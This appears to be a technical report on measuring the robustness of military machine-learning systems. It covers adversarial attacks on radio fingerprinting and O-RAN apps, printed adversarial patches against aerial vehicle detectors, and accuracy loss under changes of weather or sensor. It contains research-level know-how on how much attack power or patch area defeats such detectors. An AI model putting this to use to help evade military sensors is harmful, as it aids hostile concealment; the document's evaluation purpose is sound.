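Transmitter identification, or radio fingerprinting, could help a network block an intruder who has stolen a password. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to identify ten LoRa radios, a low-power type used for sensors.

A PGD attack with one thousandth of the signal's power (a PSR of −30 dB) reduced one network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, an untargeted success rate of 94.8%. However, the paper also reports a 96.2% success rate for the same attack at −54 dB, while stating that success rises with power. At least one of these success rates, or its PSR, seems to be wrong. Gaussian noise of the same power as the attack had hardly any effect.

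Ma and colleagues calculate the untargeted success rate by dividing the number of wrong labels under attack by the number of test signals, so errors the network would have made anyway count as successes. This adds at most 2.4 percentage points for a network that is 97.6% accurate, but far more for a weaker one. They criticise an earlier study whose system was only 61% accurate without an attack. An attack that had no effect on that system would have a success rate of 39% under their formula.

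The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, two systems each receive 1,000 signals, and the signals they already get wrong stay wrong under attack.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 950 | 700 |
| Correct answers that the attack makes wrong | 475 | 280 |
| Total wrong under attack | 525 | 580 |
| Success rate over all signals | 52.5% | 58% |
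| Success rate over signals correct without an attack | 50% | 40% |

A does better on the first rate and B on the second. An operator needs the first rate to know how often the system will be wrong under attack, while a developer needs the second to know how much harm the attack adds. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate both.

The meaning of an attack's success rate also depends on the number of radios. A universal perturbation, which is the same for every signal, levelled off at a success rate of about 90%. At high power it made the system attribute every signal to the same radio, so that radio's own signals, a tenth of the total, still counted as correct. A 90% success rate with ten radios can therefore mean that the system has become useless, while the same failure with two radios would give a rate of only 50%.

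For access control, the two kinds of error need separate rates:

false acceptance rate = impostors admitted ÷ all attempts by impostors

false rejection rate = authorised radios refused ÷ all attempts by authorised radios

If 990 friendly radios and ten hostile ones try to join a network, a system that admits them all is 99% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. Requiring a closer match reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. How strict the system should be depends on whether it is worse to admit an intruder or to cut off a friendly unit in combat.

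The system in the 2025 study always names one of its ten known radios, so it cannot reject an unknown one, and its scores measure neither rate directly. The closest test of false acceptance was a targeted attack, in which the researchers tried to make every signal look like one chosen radio. The success rate was 21.3% at a PSR of −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB. But this rate includes the chosen radio's own signals. If those were a tenth of the test set and the system still recognised them all at −30 dB, the attack changed the label of only 12.6% of the other signals.

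Ma and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack, in which they calculated universal perturbations using other radios and a different type of network. They left the start of each signal unaltered because an attacker would need that time to synchronise. One such perturbation had a success rate of 81.7% at a PSR of −18 dB. They report this as 81.3% higher than the rate for Gaussian noise, presumably meaning percentage points.

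However, they added the perturbations to processed spectrograms, which show how a signal's strength at each frequency changes over time. The PSR compares spectrogram values, which do not simply add up when two radio signals overlap. The comparison with noise is therefore at equal power only in the spectrogram, and it doesn't show how much power an attacker would have to transmit.

### Control applications in open radio access networks

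An open radio access network, or O-RAN, lets an operator combine equipment from different suppliers and control its base stations with third-party applications. Some of these applications must react within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while others have more time. The applications share stores of network data, so a malicious one with write permission can alter the data that another reads.

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked one application of each kind. The fast one checks spectrograms for signs of a jammer. If it finds one, the base station adapts its modulation and coding to keep errors low. Otherwise, the base station uses a fixed setting. The attackers trained substitute networks on the application's observed inputs and outputs.

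The researchers measured accuracy and average perturbation distance, the mean l2 distance between the original and altered inputs. They tested perturbations calculated separately for each input and universal ones. These are the results for one substitute:

| Perturbation | ε | Average distance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each input | 0.2 | 0.194 | 66.2% |
| Separate for each input | 0.5 | 0.413 | 22.1% |
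| Universal | 0.2 | 0.064 | 89.2% |
| Universal | 0.5 | 0.159 | 37.3% |

The separate perturbations do more damage than the universal one at the same ε, but less at a similar distance (first row versus last). With a different substitute, the separate perturbations did more damage on both comparisons.

The distances also don't match the published formula. The separate perturbations move every value by ε, and a spectrogram contains 49,152 values, so the l2 distance at ε = 0.05 should be about 11. The reported distance is 0.05, which suggests that it is an average per value. In the experiment on the slower application, the distances exceed ε, so comparing the two sets of distances could be misleading.

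Gajjar and colleagues also list F1 as a metric but report accuracy in their results. F1 would have been informative, because accuracy treats missed jammers and false alarms alike. Suppose that half the spectrograms contain jamming. An application that misses half the jammers and raises no false alarms is 75% accurate, as is one that finds every jammer but raises a false alarm on half the clean spectrograms. The first has an F1 score of 67% for jamming, and the second has 80%. The first application would often leave the base station on a fixed setting while under attack.

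Accuracy also does not measure whether an attack meets the deadline. Calculating a separate perturbation for each spectrogram with the substitute in the table took four seconds, so 87.5% of spectrograms would have passed unaltered. A faster substitute took 1.4 seconds and would have missed 64.5%. The attacker can avoid this delay by preparing a universal perturbation in advance.

The researchers measured the effect on the network by sending traffic from a phone to a base station while a real jammer was transmitting. With no attack on its data, the application detected the jammer and the base station adapted. With a universal perturbation, the application failed to detect the jammer, the block error rate (BLER) rose, and throughput, the rate at which data gets through, fell. Separate perturbations often arrived too late, so their effect was inconsistent. The paper shows these results as curves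 and gives no figures for the loss. Because the jammer was present throughout, the difference between the curves shows what the attack added.

A change in a data store has no radio power, so a tester can't match it with a jammer of equal power. A tester could instead measure how much stronger the jammer would have to be to cause the same loss of throughput with the application working properly. A result in decibels would let an officer compare the attack on the data with a threat already in the plan.

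The slower application saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. Gajjar and colleagues tested it on an emulated network with three coverage cells, each overlapping two smaller cells that provide extra capacity. In one test of the classifier, a universal perturbation produced the attacker's chosen decision in 68.8% of attempts and some wrong decision in 90.0%. On the emulated network, an attack switched off two of the six capacity cells at peak time. Their users moved to the coverage cells, and throughput dropped. The same wrong decision at night might have harmed nobody, so reports of attack success rates should include the traffic at the time and the throughput lost.

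### From simulated channels to real ones

The simulation by Chen and colleagues adds the perturbation at the receiver, so the channel cannot distort it. Bahramali and colleagues made their simulation more realistic by giving each perturbation a random phase shift, because an attacker would struggle to synchronise with the transmitter. Noise jamming depends much less on distortion and phase, so comparing the two over an idealised channel tends to favour the designed attack.

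Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning*, recommend following simulation with emulation, in which real radios transmit over artificial channels that testers can control and repeat. Over-the-air tests then add real channels, but typically in fixed settings. Ma and colleagues, for example, recorded real radios that stood still two metres from the receiver, with a clear line of sight. A force that communicates from moving vehicles would need emulated tests across many speeds and distances, followed by field trials at a few of them.

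## Detecting vehicles from above when patches are used against the detector

Armed forces also use machine learning to search images from drones, aircraft and satellites for vehicles. An opponent who can't alter the image files can still alter the scene, for example by fixing a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, to a vehicle's roof. The attacker can choose any printable colours inside the patch but can't change anything outside it. The attack is therefore limited by the area of the patch rather than by a maximum change per pixel, such as 8/255.

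An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users normally see only the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5. A patch can hide a vehicle, change its label or make the detector report vehicles that do not exist.

### Average precision

To score a detector, a tester compares its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real vehicles. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

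IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real vehicle reaches a chosen threshold, commonly 0.5. A second box on the same vehicle counts as a false positive.

This threshold is harder to reach for small objects. At 15 cm per pixel, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 30 by 12 pixels. A box of the right size that is two pixels off in both directions has an IoU of 0.64 and counts as correct. At 30 cm per pixel, the car covers 15 by 6 pixels, and the same two-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.41. The detection then counts as false and the car as missed, although an analyst would see a box on the car.

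Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) combines the two. The tester sorts the detections by confidence and recalculates precision and recall after each one. In this invented example, an image contains four vehicles and the detector returns four boxes:

| Detection | Confidence | Correct | Precision so far | Recall so far |
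|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.80 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |

AP is the area under the plot of precision against recall. If Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall after detection k, and R₀ is 0,

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. The false detection and the missed vehicle add nothing, and the false detection also lowers the precision of the next detection. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all types of object. A common version, from the COCO collection of everyday photographs, also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so detectors that draw tighter boxes score higher.

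### Different failures with the same score

Suppose two detectors each search for ten vehicles. The first finds five and reports nothing else, so its AP is 0.5. The second finds all ten, but for each correct detection it also reports a false one with slightly higher confidence. Its precision is therefore 50% at each correct detection, and its AP is also 0.5. A commander looking for a missile launcher would prefer the second detector, while an analyst with too many images to check might prefer the first.

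AP can also stay high when a detector fails badly. A detector that finds 99 of 100 vehicles without a false detection has an AP of 0.99, even if the missed vehicle is the only one that matters. False detections don't affect AP if they score below every real vehicle. If a detector gives all ten vehicles scores above 0.8 and makes 1,000 false detections with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, its AP is 1, but an analyst using a threshold of 0.5 has to look through 1,010 boxes.

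Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that AP can also exaggerate the effect of an attack on self-driving cars. A patch may split the box around a pedestrian into several smaller boxes, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. AP then falls almost to zero, but the car would still brake. They propose a stricter measure, which counts a person as hidden only if no box overlaps that person's true box at all. The score is the share of images with at least one hidden person.

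This measure is less suitable for a crowded car park seen from above. The box the detector draws around one parked car may overlap the true box of its neighbour, so the neighbour could count as seen even if the detector missed it completely. An image with one hidden vehicle also counts the same as an image with fifty. A tester could instead count each vehicle separately and treat it as hidden if no box is centred on it.

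### Printed patches over a street and a car park

Early attacks on aerial detectors often only edited image files, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022). In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed their patches and photographed them from above. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, at a height of 40 metres, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector, which they had adapted to find cars from above. They had complete knowledge of the detector and designed the patches on images of the same two places.

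One type of patch, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, lay on the car's roof. The other consisted of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide. The researchers measured each patch's effect on the objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. For the printed patches, they calculated

objectness score ratio = mean score with the patch ÷ mean score without it

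The table shows the average fall in the score. For the printed patches, this is one minus the ratio, given as a range because results differed between cars and conditions.

| Patch and scene | Added to image files | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71% | 66–80% |
| Around the car, side street | 81% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park | 88% | 25–79% |

The strips worked better than the roof patch on image files of the same street, but the roof patch worked better in the printed test. A tester who had relied on image files would have identified the wrong patch as the greater threat.

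Covering part of a car also makes it harder to detect, whatever the pattern. A randomly patterned roof patch added to image files lowered the score by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. Du and colleagues give no such comparison for printed patches, so we can't tell how much of those patches' effect came from their design.

The ratio doesn't show whether the detector missed the car either. Suppose a car scores 0.9 in every frame without a patch. If the patch lowers the score to 0.45 in every frame, the ratio is 0.5 and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 never reports the car. If the patch lowers the score to zero in half the frames and has no effect in the others, the ratio is again 0.5, but the detector reports the car in half the frames. The researchers therefore also calculated a normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the car is detected with the patch,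 divided by the share without it.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also found that strips around the car worked best on image files, while roof patches worked best in the real world. However, its patch sizes and range of results for the printed roof patch, 0.197 to 0.343, are identical to those from the earlier side-street test, so a buyer should not count the two papers as independent trials.

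### A failed trial in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a very different result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Most of them worked at RAND, a US research organisation. They put patches on a Jeep's roof or on the ground along its route, and filmed it from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The largest patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square.

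They attacked four versions of another detector, Faster R-CNN. These are the results for two versions when the researchers added a patch 320 pixels square to image files:

| Images used to adapt the detector | Measure | No patch | Random pattern | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from aircraft | mAP | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| | Mean recall | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Taken from a low-flying drone | mAP | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
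| | Mean recall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The designed patch drastically reduced mAP for both detectors. Recall also fell sharply for the first detector, but the second still found nearly as many vehicles as before. In the example images, the patch produced many false detections. An opponent could use it as a decoy to waste analysts' time, but it would not hide a vehicle well from the second detector. Recall is a limited measure here because it counts up to 100 boxes per image, including low-confidence boxes that an analyst might never see.

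Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. They suspect that scale was the main reason. They designed one patch, 160 pixels wide, using satellite images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, so it represented an object 48 metres across. The printed version was about one fortieth of that width and would have covered only four by four pixels in such an image. Even on image files, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect in one example.

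The printed patch in the desert covered 1.5 square metres and the roof patch that worked in the side street covered 1.0, so area alone can't explain the difference in results. Du and colleagues filmed from closer, designed their patches on images of the test sites and simulated the real size of the patch. They also aimed only to lower the detector's scores for cars, while the RAND patches were designed to cause errors of any kind. The trials differed in too many ways for us to say which difference mattered most.

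A second RAND publication appears to describe the same trial but gives a milder account. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, write that the patches distracted the detectors until the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres). In their example, the detector drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. That would be a failure under AP if neither box fitted well enough, but an analyst would still see that something was there. They also write that attacks on image files cut detection rates to nearly zero for all three models. If they mean the models in the table, mAP fell that far but recall did not.

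### ARMOR and attackers who know the defence

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a defence for users who have only a few hundred labelled images of the place they want to watch. They used the same detector and side-street images as Du and colleagues, with 780 images for training and 63 for testing. In their threat model, the attacker wants to hide a car and may place one patch on its roof. The same pattern has to work in every image, use printable colours and allow for changes in size, angle and light.

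The researchers compared two levels of knowledge:

- For a transferred patch, the attacker designs the pattern against a publicly available detector and knows nothing of the defence. The attacker does have the defender's training images, which is generous to the attacker.
- For a defence-aware patch, the attacker also knows the defence, including the parameters of the detector after its final training.

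ARMOR puts patches with random patterns on the cars in the training images, so that the detector learns to recognise a car with something on its roof. For part of the training, it also blacks out everything outside the cars' bounding boxes, so that the detector relies less on the background. The last phase mixes in complete images to stop the detector treating any area that isn't black as a car.

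The table shows the mean confidence for real cars and the AP as the researchers added each step. The first row already includes simulated weather in the training images.

| Training | Confidence: no patch | Transferred | Defence-aware | AP: no patch | Transferred | Defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the site | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Plus random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
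| Plus black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Plus mixed images (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Under the defence-aware patch, the ordinary detector in the first row had a mean confidence of only 0.14, so it would miss most cars at a threshold of 0.5. Its AP was still 0.95, because AP depends only on the order of the scores and the cars still ranked above almost everything else. The version with black backgrounds had a higher confidence, 0.59, but its AP fell to 0.30 because it made many false detections. ARMOR's advantage over ordinary training is slight in AP (0.97 against 0.95) but large in confidence (0.62 against 0.14).

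A high AP at low confidence suggests that a user could find the cars again by lowering the threshold. But the user doesn't know which images contain a patch, and a threshold low enough for the attacked images might produce many false detections in the others. Separate AP figures for clean and attacked images don't show whether one threshold would work for both. A tester would need to apply the same threshold to both sets and report precision and recall for each.

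Wang and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, PAD, which tries to find and mask patches, and SHIELD, which compresses images to remove fine patterns. They ran PAD with and without an extra model that outlines objects. With each of these defences, confidence was at least 0.91 without a patch, between 0.31 and 0.48 with a transferred patch, and at most 0.30 with a defence-aware patch. Randomised smoothing also did badly against random patterns, with a confidence of 0.46 and an AP of 0.72. It protects against small changes across the whole image rather than a large change in one place, such as a patch.

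For these other defences, however, "defence-aware" is misleading because the researchers designed the patch against the underlying detector, not against the smoothing, masking or compression. An adaptive attack on these defences might lower their scores further, so the comparison probably doesn't exaggerate ARMOR's lead.

The main claim, an improvement of up to 0.32 in confidence over earlier defences, agrees with the reported results (0.62 against 0.30). Other claims need more care:

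- The confidence of "over 0.90" without a patch applies to the main test. It fell to 0.68 with a much smaller detector and 0.65 with blurred images of moving toy cars, where the ordinary detector scored 0.95.
- The score of 0.62 against defence-aware patches depends on how the attacker searches. When the search began from a random pattern instead of the transferred patch, ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.
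- Mean confidence doesn't give the share of cars found. ARMOR's scores under the original defence-aware attack had a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a normal distribution, about 27% of the cars would fall below 0.5.

Printed transferred patches in the side-street setting gave similar results to those on image files. Confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01 for the detector without any training on the site, from 0.96 to 0.38 for the ordinary trained detector, and from 0.92 to 0.75 for ARMOR. These results support the earlier finding that printed patches can work at close range, but they come from the same kind of scene and attack. The researchers did not print defence-aware patches for this test, so ARMOR's physical results apply only to an opponent who doesn't know about it.

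### HEART's measures for each kind of error

HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is an open-source library for testing image models for the US Department of Defense. It is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of test tools from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a presentation page, IBM created HEART with the JATIC programme. IBM hosts the code. HEART uses a selection of attacks and defences from ART, which the Linux Foundation AI and Data Foundation maintains. Testers should therefore check HEART's attack settings, as with Armory.

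HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, a page of its documentation, recommends measuring performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries to the model. For a patch, the natural measure of size is its area relative to the vehicle. The page also recommends separate measures for objects that disappear, objects that the detector invents and objects that it labels wrongly, but it gives no formulas. A tester could use these:

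hidden rate = vehicles that the patch makes the detector miss ÷ vehicles found without the patch

mislabelling rate = vehicles that the patch makes the detector mislabel ÷ vehicles labelled correctly without the patch

invention rate = additional false detections ÷ number of images

Suppose a detector finds and correctly labels 80 of 100 vehicles in 50 images. With patches in the scene, it misses 12 of those 80 (a hidden rate of 15%), mislabels another 8 (a mislabelling rate of 10%) and adds 300 false detections (an invention rate of six per image). A force that wants to avoid an ambush would look first at the hidden rate, while one with few analysts might worry more about the invention rate.

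HEART distinguishes robust performance, which covers all inputs, from adversarial performance, which covers only those the model got right before the attack. In the example, robust performance is 60% and adversarial performance is 75%. HEART's page describes mAP as a difference between the true and predicted boxes, which is too vague to calculate mAP from, so a test plan should state the IoU threshold and the version of AP.

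### Could an opponent use patches in the field?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research suggests. To support this, they first compare their trial with surveillance from an aircraft at 25,000 feet and 250 km away, and estimate that an opponent might need patches at least as large as football fields. Such patches could protect only targets that rarely move.

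A patch's size in the image depends on the lens as well as the distance, because a longer lens puts more pixels on the same patch. A test report should therefore give the ground distance covered by one pixel as well as the range. The viewing angle is harder for the attacker to overcome. From 30 degrees above the horizon, a flat roof patch appears at half its true length along the line of sight. From an altitude of 25,000 feet and 250 km away, it would appear at no more than about 3% of its true length. The attacker can't choose the angle, and a patch designed for a view from directly above may be useless from the side.

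The researchers also point out that a detector searches every frame of a video. Even if a patch hid the vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector would find it once every 3.3 seconds on average, at 30 frames per second. They consider this enough for a good tracking program to follow the vehicle. But the detections may be clustered. In ten minutes of video, 1% is 180 frames, and all of them could fall within one six-second stretch as the vehicle passes through shade. The longest time without a detection would be more informative than the average time between detections.

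The RAND researchers' argument that attackers need too much knowledge is weaker. In their own test on small CIFAR-10 photographs, an attacker who knew everything reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker with neither the training data nor the model's design still reduced it to 18%. That attack changed whole image files, so it is limited evidence about printed patches, but it gives no reason to think that secrecy alone would protect a detector.

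They recommend running several detectors at different image scales and combining cameras with other sensors, since a printed pattern would not fool a radar. Ordinary objects can disturb radar too. In a simulation, metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut the mAP of a radar image detector from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. Defenders can often adapt in this way, but only after they notice the attack, and the detector gives no alert when a vehicle is successfully hidden.

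The study covers only hiding and leaves decoys for later work. This gap is important because false detections were the clearest effect of the RAND patches on image files. An opponent could use false detections to overload analysts without hiding anything.

Later publications agree with part of the argument. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that attacks from academic research may fail in real situations, and that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical for an attacker who has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence but still recommends that testers attack the AI component itself. These positions are compatible because an attack that is unlikely today can still be worth testing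 if a detector will be in service for many years, especially since the printed patches in the side street worked from 40 metres, a height at which small drones can fly.

### What to report from a patch test

A tester should report hidden, invented and mislabelled vehicles separately, at the confidence threshold that operators will use. Average precision (AP) can accompany these figures as a summary. For video, the report should also give the longest time the detector lost each vehicle, because the vehicle could move unseen for that long.

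Each result also needs a record of the conditions that produced it: the range, the ground distance per pixel, the viewing angle, the area and position of the patch, and what the attacker knew. Separate results for several ranges and angles are better than an average over them. A hidden rate of 40% could mean that a patch hides four vehicles in ten at any distance, or that it hides every vehicle below 60 metres and none above 100. In the second case, a drone crew could avoid the problem by flying higher.

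Tests on image files are easy enough to run on many patches and defences, but they ranked the two patch types in the wrong order in the side street. The tester should therefore print several of the most promising patches of each type and film them with the sensor the force will use. The same flights should include the vehicle without a patch, with a random pattern of equal size, and under an ordinary camouflage net or sheet. As with jamming, a designed patch is a new threat only if it works better than the ordinary method.

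## Target recognition when weather, sensor or place changes

A target recognition system can fail when the weather, sensor or region differs from those in its training data, even if no opponent interferes. Two reported military cases show how this happens, although neither has a published test.

### An Air Force experiment and Project Maven

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view, then several missiles in data from a second sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He blamed the training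 data.

The 90% in the headline is therefore the program's confidence, not a measured accuracy. The article says the program performed well under perfect conditions but gives no figure, so we can't calculate how far its accuracy fell. It also calls the change a "subtle tweak", although the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed. To find out which of these changes mattered, a tester would need to try all eight combinations of old and new sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles.

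Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, said in a radio interview (Fresh Air, 2026) that developers had trained the vision models on images from the Middle East. When the models had to find Russian tanks in the snow in Ukraine in early 2022, they did not produce detections that US forces wanted to rely on. She adds in a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that the US team gathered new satellite images and retrained the models on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

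Besides the problem with snow, the system often had delays of eight seconds because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times, and some data could get lost on the way, Manson told Fresh Air. A tank moving at 40 km/h covers about 90 metres in eight seconds. Even a perfect detector would have reported the tank in the wrong place, so retraining alone could not have fixed the system.

Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its first deployment, in Somalia. That would be a precision below 50%, but precision does not measure how many people and vehicles the models missed. During one raid, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Kraus also reports that US forces later passed Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in one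 day with Maven's help, which shows that people used the system but not how often it was right.

All three accounts of Maven depend on Manson's reporting, and none compares the system's accuracy in snow with its accuracy in desert. They are good evidence that a change of place caused trouble, but they don't show how much.

### Performance drop and corruption error

The simplest measure of such a change is the performance drop:

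performance drop = accuracy under the original conditions − accuracy under the new conditions

The drop can hide large differences. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared image classifiers trained on real photographs with others trained on generated images, and tested both with simulated noise, blur and snow. The first three columns below are from its results.

| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in snow | Drop (points) | Snow error relative to ResNet50 |
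|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Real | 80.1% | 44.3% | 35.8 | 1.00 |
| SynResNet50 | Generated | 42.9% | 7.1% | 35.8 | 1.67 |
| SynCLR | Generated | 80.5% | 40.4% | 40.1 | 1.07 |
| ConvNeXt | Real | 85.5% | 65.4% | 20.1 | 0.62 |
| DeiT | Real | 84.6% | 69.0% | 15.6 | 0.56 |

ResNet50 and SynResNet50 have the same drop in accuracy, but ResNet50 still classifies 44% of the snowy images correctly, while SynResNet50 classifies only 7% correctly. ConvNeXt is slightly more accurate than DeiT on clean images but less accurate in snow, so a buyer who saw only clean accuracy would choose the worse model for snowy conditions.

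The last column uses corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They apply each type of corruption at five levels of severity and divide the model's errors by those of a reference model:

corruption error = Σ model's error rate at each severity ÷ Σ reference model's error rate at each severity

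The mean corruption error divides a model's error rate on each type of corruption by that of a reference model, then averages these ratios over all types. A ratio below 1 means that the model makes fewer errors than the reference. Dividing by the reference stops the hardest corruptions, on which every model makes many errors, from dominating the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as their reference.

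The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, models A and B have similar average error rates:

| | Error in fog | Error with blur | Mean corruption error, reference 1 | Mean corruption error, reference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 30% | 28% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Reference 1 | 40% | 80% | | |
| Reference 2 | 80% | 40% | | |

Reference 1 makes many errors on blurred images, so B's advantage there has little effect on the scores and A ranks first. Reference 2 makes many errors on foggy images, so B ranks first. A supplier could pick the reference that favours its product. A military user also needs the error rates themselves, because a model with half the errors of a poor reference may still be useless.

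### Worst-group accuracy

An average over a test set can hide a condition in which the model fails. Worst-group accuracy avoids this by dividing the test images into groups, such as desert, forest and snow, and reporting the lowest accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest value of (correct answers in group g ÷ images in group g)

Suppose a model classifies 855 of 900 desert images correctly, 51 of 60 forest images and 12 of 40 snow images. Its overall accuracy is 91.8%, but its worst-group accuracy, on snow, is 30%. Brown and colleagues recommend looking at subsets of the test data like this, even if nobody knows how often each condition will occur. This suits military use because a force can't always choose where it will fight.

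Small groups make the figure unreliable. With only 40 snow images, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% runs from about 18% to 45%. The lowest of many scores will also look bad by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups of 40 images, its lowest group score will typically be about 80%. A tester who finds a low-scoring group should therefore collect new images of it and test again before concluding that the model is weak there.

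The groups also have to reflect the differences that affect the model's performance. A model might work in snow from above and in the desert from the side, but fail in snow from the side. Results grouped only by weather or only by angle could still look acceptable, so the tester needs at least some groups that combine the two.

### Calibration error

The Air Force program's confidence was potentially more harmful than its low accuracy, because an operator who sees a low confidence can look for other evidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of its answers with a confidence of 90% are correct. To measure this, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

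calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

If the Air Force program gave every answer a confidence of 90% and was right 25% of the time, all its answers would fall in one bin, and the calibration error would be the gap between the two figures, 65 percentage points. An operator who trusted the stated confidence would expect 18 of 20 such reports to be correct, but only about five would be.

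Simpson's remark could also mean that the program was highly confident in nine answers out of ten. The calibration error would then depend on its confidence in each answer, which he did not give. The calculation above therefore only illustrates the measure and is not a result of the experiment.

The weighting in the formula can make a serious fault look small. If only 100 of 1,000 answers fall in the bin with the 65-point gap and the others are perfectly calibrated, the calibration error is 6.5 points. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in its answer for each of 1,000 images, 900 showing desert and 100 showing snow. If it is right on 875 of the desert images and 25 of the snow images, its accuracy in the bin is exactly 90%. The calibration error is then zero, even though its confidence on the snow images is 65 points too high. A tester should therefore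 calculate calibration error separately for each condition.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that is right 25% of the time and always gives a confidence of 25% is perfectly calibrated, but it correctly identifies no more targets than an overconfident model with the same accuracy.

### Raising a disturbance step by step

In one method from the NATO survey by de Marchi and colleagues, the tester adds haze, blur or another disturbance in steps until accuracy falls below the requirement, then reports how strong the disturbance was at that point. Haze belongs to the operational space and a damaged lens to the failure space, so they need separate limits.

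Suppose a force requires 80% accuracy and tests a classifier on 200 images at each level of haze:

| Visibility | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 188 | 94% |
| 5 km | 182 | 91% |
| 3 km | 172 | 86% |
| 2 km | 156 | 78% |
| 1 km | 110 | 55% |

The tester can report that the classifier met the requirement down to a visibility of 3 km. A commander can compare that figure with a weather forecast, but can't do the same with a mean corruption error of 0.6. The severity steps should use physical units where possible, because "haze severity 3" means something only to people who know the software that produced it.

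With 200 images, the 95% confidence interval at 2 km runs from about 72% to 83%, so the classifier may still meet the requirement there. At 3 km, the lower end of the interval is just above 80%. A careful report would list a pass at 3 km, an undecided result at 2 km and a failure at 1 km. Testing more images at 2 km could settle whether the classifier passes at that distance.

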